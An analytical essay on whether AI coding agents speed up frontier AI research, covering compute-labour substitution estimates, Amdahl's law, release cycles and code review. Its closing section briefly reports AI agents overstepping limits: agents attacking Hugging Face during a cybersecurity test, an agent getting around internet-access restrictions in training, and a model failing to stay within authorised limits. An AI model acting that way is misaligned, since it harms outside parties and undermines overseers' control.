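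Total use of agents is still modest. In October, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260. A thousand such researchers would use at least $815 million a year at customer prices, or about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. That share could grow quickly. Coding inference's share of research compute rose 100-fold in the first half of the year, and the median researcher's use rose 62 per cent between September and October. If total use grew at that monthly rate for another six months, it would rise 18-fold, to nearly 30 per cent of the 2026 budget. OpenAI would probably ration agents before then, or find cheaper models for the simpler tasks.

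Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat inference compute and the compute for experiments as separate research inputs. They warn that if better models need much more inference to be useful in research, slow growth in inference compute would reduce the benefit of those models. A laboratory might then have agents that could do most of its engineering but too few chips to run them on all of that work.

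One heavy user's agents can already use as much compute as a large research project. On the assumptions above, the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage would use about 420,000 chip-hours in a year, similar to what Khatri and colleagues used for their entire study of how RL scales.

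## How far one input can replace another

Agents can give a laboratory much more labour within weeks, while new chips usually take a year or more to arrive. How much the extra labour speeds up research depends on how well it can replace compute, for example by letting researchers choose their experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Most studies combine research talent and implementation into one input, labour, and examine how easily it replaces compute for experiments.

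### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is the percentage by which a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down increases its compute per employee when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on the input that has become relatively cheaper. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and the laboratory spends a growing share on the input that has become more expensive, because it can't easily do without it.

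The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

$$G = \left[(1-\alpha)\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *G* is research effort, *E* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and *α* is the weight on labour. As *σ* approaches 1, this becomes the formula with fixed exponents from the opening section. The table sets today's compute, labour and effort to 1, gives the two inputs equal weight, and holds compute fixed while labour grows.

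| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, the formula reduces to 1/(0.5/*E* + 0.5/*L*). With *E* held at 1, ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The first 0.5 remains however much labour is added, so effort never passes 2. Any elasticity below 1 implies such a ceiling, although the ceiling is very high when the elasticity is just below 1.

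The result also depends on the weight given to each input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute takes about two thirds of a laboratory's research spending, and they use that share as its weight. Ten times the labour then raises effort only 2.2 times at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the most that extra labour can raise effort falls from 2 times to 1.5 times.

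AI agents need chips too, so using them for research labour may reduce the compute left for experiments. If a laboratory moved a fifth of its experiment compute to agents that gave it ten times the labour, research effort would rise to 1.5 times its previous level at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, compared with 1.8 times if experiment compute stayed fixed. At an elasticity of zero, effort would fall by a fifth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour replaces human labour, leaves this division of compute to future research.

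### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure this elasticity at frontier laboratories. They had 27 yearly observations, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. At that mix, a further dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys, which implies

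$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here *w* is average pay and *r* is the price of an operation. The elasticity is the slope of a line through the observations. The constant can differ between laboratories, so a laboratory that always uses a lot of compute per person doesn't distort the slope.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook and the price of compute from chip rental rates. For pay, they used DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for other years and companies. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of each laboratory's estimated training compute, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

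The slope, which is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, making the two strong substitutes. At that elasticity, if the price of compute fell tenfold relative to pay, a laboratory would use about 380 times as much compute per employee.

This baseline treats an operation as equally useful for research however large the frontier models are. But a trial that was large enough to guide the design of GPT-2 may be a poor guide to a model thousands of times bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

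$$N = x\,\frac{E}{T}$$

*T* is training compute, and *x* accounts for extrapolation from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the final one, *x* is 1,000. In this version, the elasticity was estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

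### How the same data give both answers

The two versions use the prices of different things. Suppose a laboratory's pay and headcount stay the same while the price of an operation falls to a tenth of what it was. In response, the laboratory uses 100 times as much compute for experiments and makes its final training run 100 times as large.

If the input is compute, a tenfold fall in its relative price has led to a hundredfold rise in its use, so the elasticity is 2. If the input is near-frontier experiments, each one now takes 100 times as many operations at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs the same number of experiments per employee despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

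The choice between 2.58 and zero depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models they inform. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, as scaling laws show, but the value of some methods only becomes clear at large scale.

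### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu tested both versions by changing the sample and the way they measured prices. In one test, they used local wages to predict each laboratory's relative costs, in case a laboratory's success was raising both its pay and its use of compute.

| Test | Elasticity, compute as the input | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
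| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as a predictor | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how robust the baseline estimate is. Calculating compute prices differently moved it below 1, the line between substitutes and complements, and neither 0.89 nor 1.49 is clearly different from 1. Four companies are also too few to give reliable margins of error.

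The pay figures are another weakness. Where Whitfill and Wu had only salary data, they assumed that salary made up 40 per cent of total pay in every year. If shares became a larger part of pay towards 2024, pay rose faster than they estimated, and the true baseline elasticity is lower than 2.58. The method also assumes that a laboratory can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price, but the compute it has this year depends partly on what it ordered a year or two ago.

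The fixed ratio of one third looks like the largest error, but it would not affect the slope if the true ratio were also constant. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies that research other than final runs used about nine times as much compute as the final runs did. If the ratio had been nine every year, every figure for experiment compute would be 27 times too low, which would shift each logarithm by the same amount and change only the constant.

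A ratio that changed over time would bias the estimate more. If it rose tenfold while pay rose a hundredfold relative to the price of compute, the true slope would be steeper by ln 10/ln 100, or 0.5, and the baseline elasticity would be about 3.1. There is some evidence of such changes at the Allen Institute for AI, where the ratio of development compute to compute for final runs rose from about 1 for earlier models to 4.6 for Olmo 3.

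The problem is more serious for the version with near-frontier experiments. If *E* is always a third of *T*, then *N* is always *x*/3, so Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fitted line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

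The same flaw weakens their main argument against the baseline. They note that adding training compute to the equation changed the slope, which shouldn't happen if compute were the right input. But with a fixed ratio, the slope could change because the added variable is already part of the quantity on the left. The study is most useful for showing which data are missing, but it can't establish whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

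### The case that compute won't bind early

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that automated research could probably keep accelerating until a late stage before a shortage of compute stopped it. He was answering researchers at Epoch AI, who had cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that a value close to that, with equal weights on the two inputs, would cap progress in AI software at about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers a laboratory had.

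Davidson doubts that studies of manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. For the effect of better workers, he cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed what would happen if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast, though eight guesses are thin evidence.

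Davidson also expects laboratories to reorganise. A factory that doubles its workers but not its machines gains little at first, but its managers can eventually redesign production to suit the new mix. He thinks fast AI researchers could make similar changes in days or weeks. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small runs. As algorithms became more efficient, the same chips could also run more experiments on models of a given ability.

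For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. This range depends on his judgement about what abundant labour could achieve, informed by conversations with AI researchers, so a sceptic who finds a low ceiling plausible has little reason to accept it. Davidson says that defending a low ceiling would be a viable reply.

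Davidson says that within his range the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The table above only partly supports this. With ten times the labour, effort rises to 2.8 or 3.2 times its original level, which is a small difference. With a thousand times the labour, it rises to 10 or 32 times, and a laboratory that made 10 years' progress in a year would be in a very different position from one that made 32. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

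The strongest reply is that a laboratory needs near-frontier experiments, and better algorithms don't obviously provide more of them. An efficiency gain improves trial runs and the final run equally, so the laboratory's budget still covers the same number of trials of a given size relative to the final run. Davidson answers that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If they were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

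That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but labour was growing too. If the number of possible experiments had halved while labour grew a hundredfold, research effort would have stayed almost level at an elasticity of 0.5, and progress would have slowed only as ideas became harder to find. Estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to rule out a modest slowdown. A worldwide count of possible experiments may also miss what happened inside the leading laboratories, which took a growing share of the chips and could have kept their number of experiments steady.

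### A laboratory of slow thinkers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine less labour instead of more. They compare three companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but different staff and amounts of time to think.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
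| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | None above today's median | As at a frontier laboratory | All as good as the best |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should beat NormalCorp by a similar factor, which he puts at around 20. Anyone who thinks that slower, weaker staff would greatly slow a laboratory's progress but that faster, better staff would hardly speed it up has to explain why the gains stop at the level of today's researchers.

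When inputs are complements, cutting one slows research more than increasing it by the same factor speeds research up. With two equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting labour to a nineteenth cuts a laboratory's speed to a tenth, while multiplying labour by 19 makes it only 1.9 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this argument, comparing research to growing wheat with land and water. A farm with a hundredth of the water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the water would add little.

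Some people doubt that diminishing returns make much difference at today's mix of compute and research talent. The compute available for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, so they see no reason to think that this mix is specially balanced. They imagine aliens who have our compute, but whose researchers think 50 times more slowly and are no better than our median. Those aliens could use the wheat argument about diminishing returns to dismiss the benefits of faster thinking. They would be wrong, because our laboratories would already be far ahead of theirs. Without specific evidence about where returns diminish, we can't be sure that we aren't in the aliens' position.

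A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* challenges the use of history. The number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow by seven orders of magnitude, and if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, the extra compute might well have stopped helping. The aliens could also find evidence in their own laboratories, where having so little labour for their compute would probably leave chips idle and few experiments ready to run. At frontier laboratories in 2026, researchers compete for chips. That makes it less likely that we resemble the aliens, but we can't infer from it how much better researchers could use the chips they have.

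### Steps that have to follow one another

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips would run into limits on how much work it can do at once. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, of which 80 days of work can be split up and 20 days go on experiments that each depend on the result of the last. With *n* researchers it takes

$$\text{days} = 20 + \frac{80}{n}$$

Ten researchers finish the project in 28 days, but no number of researchers could finish it in less than 20, because some experiments must run one after another. More chips would let the laboratory run more projects at once, but they wouldn't shorten this sequence.

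Standard models of research account for duplicated effort, through the exponent *λ* in the opening section, but they still imply that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) proposes that useful research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and combine the results. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

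Trammell identifies two such limits in AI research. Some calculations in training must wait for earlier ones, so a single run can't finish much sooner without faster chips or some other technical advance. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Researchers may be able to avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

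The other limit is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they don't all try the same thing. Copies of one model can share code and results instantly and don't need onboarding, which should allow a large one-time gain over human teams. But they also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

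How much these limits slow progress depends on whether tools for coordinating research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If they do, the limits never slow it. If they lag, research still speeds up, but by less, and perhaps not indefinitely. Trammell has no estimate of how fast the tools are improving. He thinks shortages of researchers have usually mattered more, so little can be learned from historical data about a limit that appears only when there are millions of researchers.

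### Experiments that could measure it

The most direct test would assign compute and labour at random. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers different compute budgets and seeing how much each improves an algorithm, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity. A trial that varied both inputs would need four groups of teams, with ordinary budgets, extra compute, extra labour, and extra compute and labour together. Extra labour may add little because teams lack compute or because their work is duplicated or sequential, and the last group is needed to tell these apart. If teams with more of both inputs also gain little, the cause is duplicated or sequential work.

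Quadrupling a team's labour should double its research effort if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and multiply it by 1.6 if the elasticity is 0.5. In a test with only a few teams, luck could easily hide that difference. Multiplying labour by 100 would make the difference much clearer, since effort should then rise 10 times in the first case and about 2 times in the second. No laboratory can add that much labour by hiring people, but one could do so with AI agents, provided that it counted the chips running the agents separately from the chips used for experiments.

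Trammell proposes a similar test of parallel work. Larger and larger groups of agents would spend a fixed period trying to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and rerunning the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. Keeping the period fixed helps to separate the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

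Cunningham and colleagues point out that a near-term forecast needs only a measure of how much research effort rises when models improve a little from their present level, rather than the whole formula. This requires much less extrapolation, but the result could change as labour grows, because complementary inputs look like good substitutes until one of them runs short.

Tests on small models also leave out the possibility that useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do, which is the point Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on. Ho and Whitfill propose checking this by testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. At the largest scale, the test would need as much compute as a frontier training run. Only a few companies have that much, and they would have to divert it from work on their next models.

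## Whether cheaper implementation shortens release cycles

A release cycle is the time between a developer's successive frontier releases. Cheaper implementation shortens it only when the next step can't start until someone writes or repairs code. If an agent builds a test in a day instead of a week, but the model's training run has two months left, the model won't come out any sooner.

### Which stages wait for what

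A model passes through roughly five stages, though they overlap because researchers work on the next model while the current one trains.

| Stage | Main work | What usually holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Choosing changes, coding them, testing them in small runs | Chips for trials, people's judgement, and code |
| Pre-training | One long run on a large stock of data | Chips |
| Post-training | RL and other adjustments | Chips, and code for practice environments |
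| Evaluation and safety testing | Measuring abilities, looking for dangerous behaviour | Testers' time, then a decision |
| Deployment | Preparing the service, choosing who gets access | Chips for customers, code for serving, and a decision |

Coding agents help most with research, because faster coding gets an experiment into the queue for chips sooner. They also help keep long runs going, but a pre-training run can take three months or more, and its length depends mainly on how many chips it has. Agents have helped less late in the release cycle. OpenAI's agents finish most monitoring tasks on their own, but only about a quarter of tasks that involve code for serving a model.

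Safety work used to come mostly at the end of the release cycle. OpenAI says it has moved this work earlier and now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. A bad result can therefore stop work on a model during post-training, and people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy it.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share *p* of the total time *T* and becomes *s* times as fast, the new total is

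$$T' = T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

Suppose that coding takes 30 per cent of a 26-week cycle. If coding becomes four times as fast, the cycle falls to 26 × (0.7 + 0.3/4), or about 20 weeks. If coding takes no time, the cycle still lasts about 18 weeks. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the true share, so the table shows other values too.

| Coding's share of a 26-week cycle | Coding twice as fast | Four times as fast | Free |
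|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 24 weeks | 23 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 30% | 22 weeks | 20 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 50% | 20 weeks | 16 weeks | 13 weeks |

Faster coding can halve the release cycle only if the coding that delays the release takes up at least half of the cycle. Engineers write a lot of code during training runs, and finishing it early saves no time if everyone is waiting for the run.

The law also assumes that the work stays the same. A laboratory that saves six weeks could release its model six weeks earlier, or keep its release date and use the time for more experiments. In the second case, faster coding would improve the model without changing the release cycle.

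Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own work. Besides the shortage of human review, Anthropic reports that employees working with Claude come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so someone still has to choose among them.

### Releases since the start of 2025

The table lists the main releases up to September 2026. The fifth column shows how many points the ECI would rise during each gap at Epoch AI's trend of 14 a year. The last column gives actual scores or estimates.

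| Developer | Release | Date | Approximate gap in weeks | ECI gain at the trend rate | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 7 | 1.8 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 | 4.3 | 150 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | At most 26 | At most 7.0 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | At most 22 | At most 5.9 | – |
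| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8 | 2.1 | 166 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 12 | 3.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 19 | 5.0 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 | 2.1 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 2.8 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 9 | 2.3 | About 161 (estimate) |
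| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 9 | 2.4 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 6 | 1.7 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Early September 2026 | 6 | 1.5 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Late September 2026 | 3 | 0.8 | – |

The list leaves out smaller updates, including several from OpenAI between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, so two of the gaps it shows are maximums. Anthropic's gaps clearly shrank, from 12–19 weeks in mid-2025 to 3–6 weeks in late summer 2026. OpenAI's pattern is less clear because it depends on which releases count. GPT-6 came 56 weeks after GPT-5 but about 8 weeks after GPT-5.6.

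Progress on the ECI didn't speed up along with releases. OpenAI gained about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to the trend Epoch AI gives. By this measure, developers are mostly releasing the same progress in smaller steps.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* provides a rough check partway through, with an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which he has heard is slightly too high. That would put the frontier 11 points above GPT-5 after eight months, a rate of about 16 a year, and leave only 5 points for the next five months. If the true score was 160, both rates would be about 15 a year, so a one-point error could make steady progress look like a fast spring and a slow summer.

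Anthropic's gap is shorter partly because it has two series of models. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 by about 12 weeks, and Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 by about 9. Within each series, the gap was about as long as the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Limited releases also make the gap harder to measure. Todd puts Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, but notes that the gap becomes three months if a full release took another month.

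### The dispute over the pace

Some developers say the underlying pace of progress has also risen. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of AI's ability to build the next generation. In an earlier account, Anthropic argued that progress will compound even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because each person directs far more work than before.

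OpenAI says many of its staff believe agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but it expects overall progress to rise less than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of people's time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the acceleration seriously enough to call for a voluntary slowdown the same weekend.

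The best support from outside the companies comes from METR's later report on Anthropic's internal progress. The report, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, concludes that progress sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR relied on private data and Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so outsiders can't check much of the result.

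Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, argued the opposite in September. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary, he also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up. But his estimate concerns self-sustaining acceleration, and release cycles could shorten without it. A one-time 20 per cent speed-up in research from agents could cut a 26-week cycle to about 22 weeks for the same gain in capability.

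Anthropic seems to have changed its position. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model in September, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged, apparently later, that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. The later statement is a better guide to the present, but "could be" is tentative, so the earlier finding may have been right about the period it covered.

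The two indices may differ because they measure different abilities. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while top scores on Epoch's depend more on progress in mathematics. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but looked close to the industry's trend on Epoch's. However, a reader pointed out to Todd that the estimate on Epoch's scale was converted from Anthropic's data. A likely explanation is therefore that Anthropic was catching up, since a laboratory that starts behind the frontier can make an unusually large jump and still end up close to the trend.

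Public scores couldn't have settled Amodei's claim by September. If the pace had doubled on 1 July, the frontier would have gained only about 2.5 extra points by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The visible effect would have been even smaller, because OpenAI had done much of the work on Astra before July. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi criticises people who changed their forecasts sharply after the METR report for reading too much into the exact points on Anthropic's graph.

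The effect of faster labour could be smaller still. Todd cites an estimate that Mythos Preview raised Anthropic researchers' productivity by a factor of 1.6, compared with the fourfold gain in the company's survey, and calculates that this would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. The opening section's fixed-exponent formula gives the same result when labour's exponent is 0.4, since 1.6<sup>0.4</sup> is about 1.2. The ECI would then rise by about 17 points a year instead of 14, a difference that would take more than one or two releases to detect.

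### Other reasons for frequent releases

Compute is the most obvious alternative cause. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If Anthropic had increased training compute unusually fast, it would have reached later gains sooner without making its researchers faster, and it couldn't have repeated the jump every few months. METR's finding counts against this explanation for late 2025. But Mythos came out the following April, and a single large training run could still explain part of its lead.

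Compute also seems a poor explanation for an industry-wide acceleration. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. But chip supply has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023. Steady growth in compute can support steady progress, but faster progress would require compute to grow faster or researchers to use it better. Noahpinion cites an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which finds that progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending.

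Developers can also release several models from one round of pre-training. Suppose research and pre-training take 16 weeks, and post-training and testing take 10. The first model comes out after 26 weeks, and two more rounds of post-training on the same base would produce the next two at 10-week intervals. Three releases would then take 46 weeks instead of 78, even if no one wrote code any faster. Cheaper implementation might still encourage this approach, because agents can help build the practice environments that each new round of RL needs.

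Several teams working at once have a similar effect. In a steady sequence of projects, the number under way is

$$N = \frac{D}{g}$$

where *D* is the time each model takes to develop and *g* is the gap between releases. If every model takes 40 weeks and the company releases one every 8 weeks, it has five in development. A company that could staff only four such projects would release a model every 10 weeks. Agents may therefore increase the number of releases by letting the same staff run more projects, even if no single model takes less time. The projects would still have to share the laboratory's chips.

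Competition gives developers a reason to release smaller improvements as soon as they are ready. Second Thoughts calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic the industry's most pivotal race. A laboratory that would once have waited to combine two improvements may release the first alone to avoid losing customers to a rival. This would raise the number of releases without changing the yearly gain, which is close to the pattern in the ECI. Teams working in parallel or reusing a base model would produce the same pattern, so the table doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

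### What happened in ordinary software

Software companies provide better records of what happens when code becomes easier to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes accepted into the shared codebase. The company put no limit on AI use, so the researchers expect its gains to be close to the most that other companies could achieve.

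By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after first using AI with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. The gain began at about 12 per cent and grew as people used the tools more.

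The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so the developers didn't appear to be splitting the same work into smaller pieces. AI raised output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but only by 12 per cent in older ones, and the latter estimate is uncertain. Frontier laboratories have fairly young codebases, so their gain may be closer to 44 per cent. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

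He and his colleagues stress that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes, and they did not count product releases. The volume of code elsewhere has grown even faster. Anthropic cites figures from GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, of about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That weekly rate is about fourteen times the 2025 average, but software users have plainly not received fourteen times as many new products.

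Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured releases directly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity in their study by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's law can roughly reproduce this gap. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30 per cent if coding had taken *p* of the work, where

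$$\frac{1}{1-p+p/2.8} = 1.3$$

This gives a share of about 36 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the example above. The match is only suggestive, because 180 per cent is the largest effect on activity rather than the average, and more activity doesn't mean the same code took less time. A frontier release also has to wait for training runs that ordinary software doesn't need. The 30 per cent rise may therefore be optimistic for an AI laboratory, unless agents also help it train better models with each run.

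### Human review as the new queue

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra code went to reviewers. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. A small increase can cause a long delay when reviewers are already busy. In a simple queue with changes arriving at random, the average time from submission to approval is

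$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where *μ* is the number of changes reviewers can handle per week and *λ* is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 100 and receive 80, a change takes a twentieth of a week, or two working hours. If they receive 95, it takes eight. About a fifth more code makes everyone wait four times as long.

The company avoided much of this delay by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't drop suddenly. However, many slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, don't show up in reversals.

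Open-source projects show a similar change, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably caused much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI received no explicit review before being closed. These pull requests also moved faster than those written by people alone, even when the contributor had little previous involvement with the code.

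Managers can therefore loosen the limit that review imposes, at some risk. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That makes it a valuable extra check on human engineers, but it would have missed about two thirds of those bugs. A bug in the code that trains a frontier model could waste weeks of chip time, so a laboratory that cuts human review to save a few hours may lengthen its release cycle.

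### Safety tests and pauses

Coding speed had little to do with the delays of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Some work resumed under tighter controls, and some stayed paused. In the illustrative cycle above, fourfold faster coding saves about six weeks, and a two-week pause would cancel a third of that saving.

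Despite the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, still matching the industry's usual rate of progress. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in tests. Engineers had already built the model. Faster coding might help OpenAI find a fix, but it can't determine how much evidence of safe behaviour is enough.

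In another incident in September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI responded with a broader halt, pausing most other work in which its most capable models use tools, including training and evaluation. In August, Anthropic had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Such pauses can affect several future releases at once if the models depend on the same training systems.

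AI may make some safety tests quicker to build and run, but it also gives testers more to examine. A more capable model can cause harm in more ways, and agents that work for days produce records too long for people to read easily. If a laboratory uses AI to check those records, it needs evidence that the checking model is reliable. Outside evaluators then need time to examine the results and ask for more tests.

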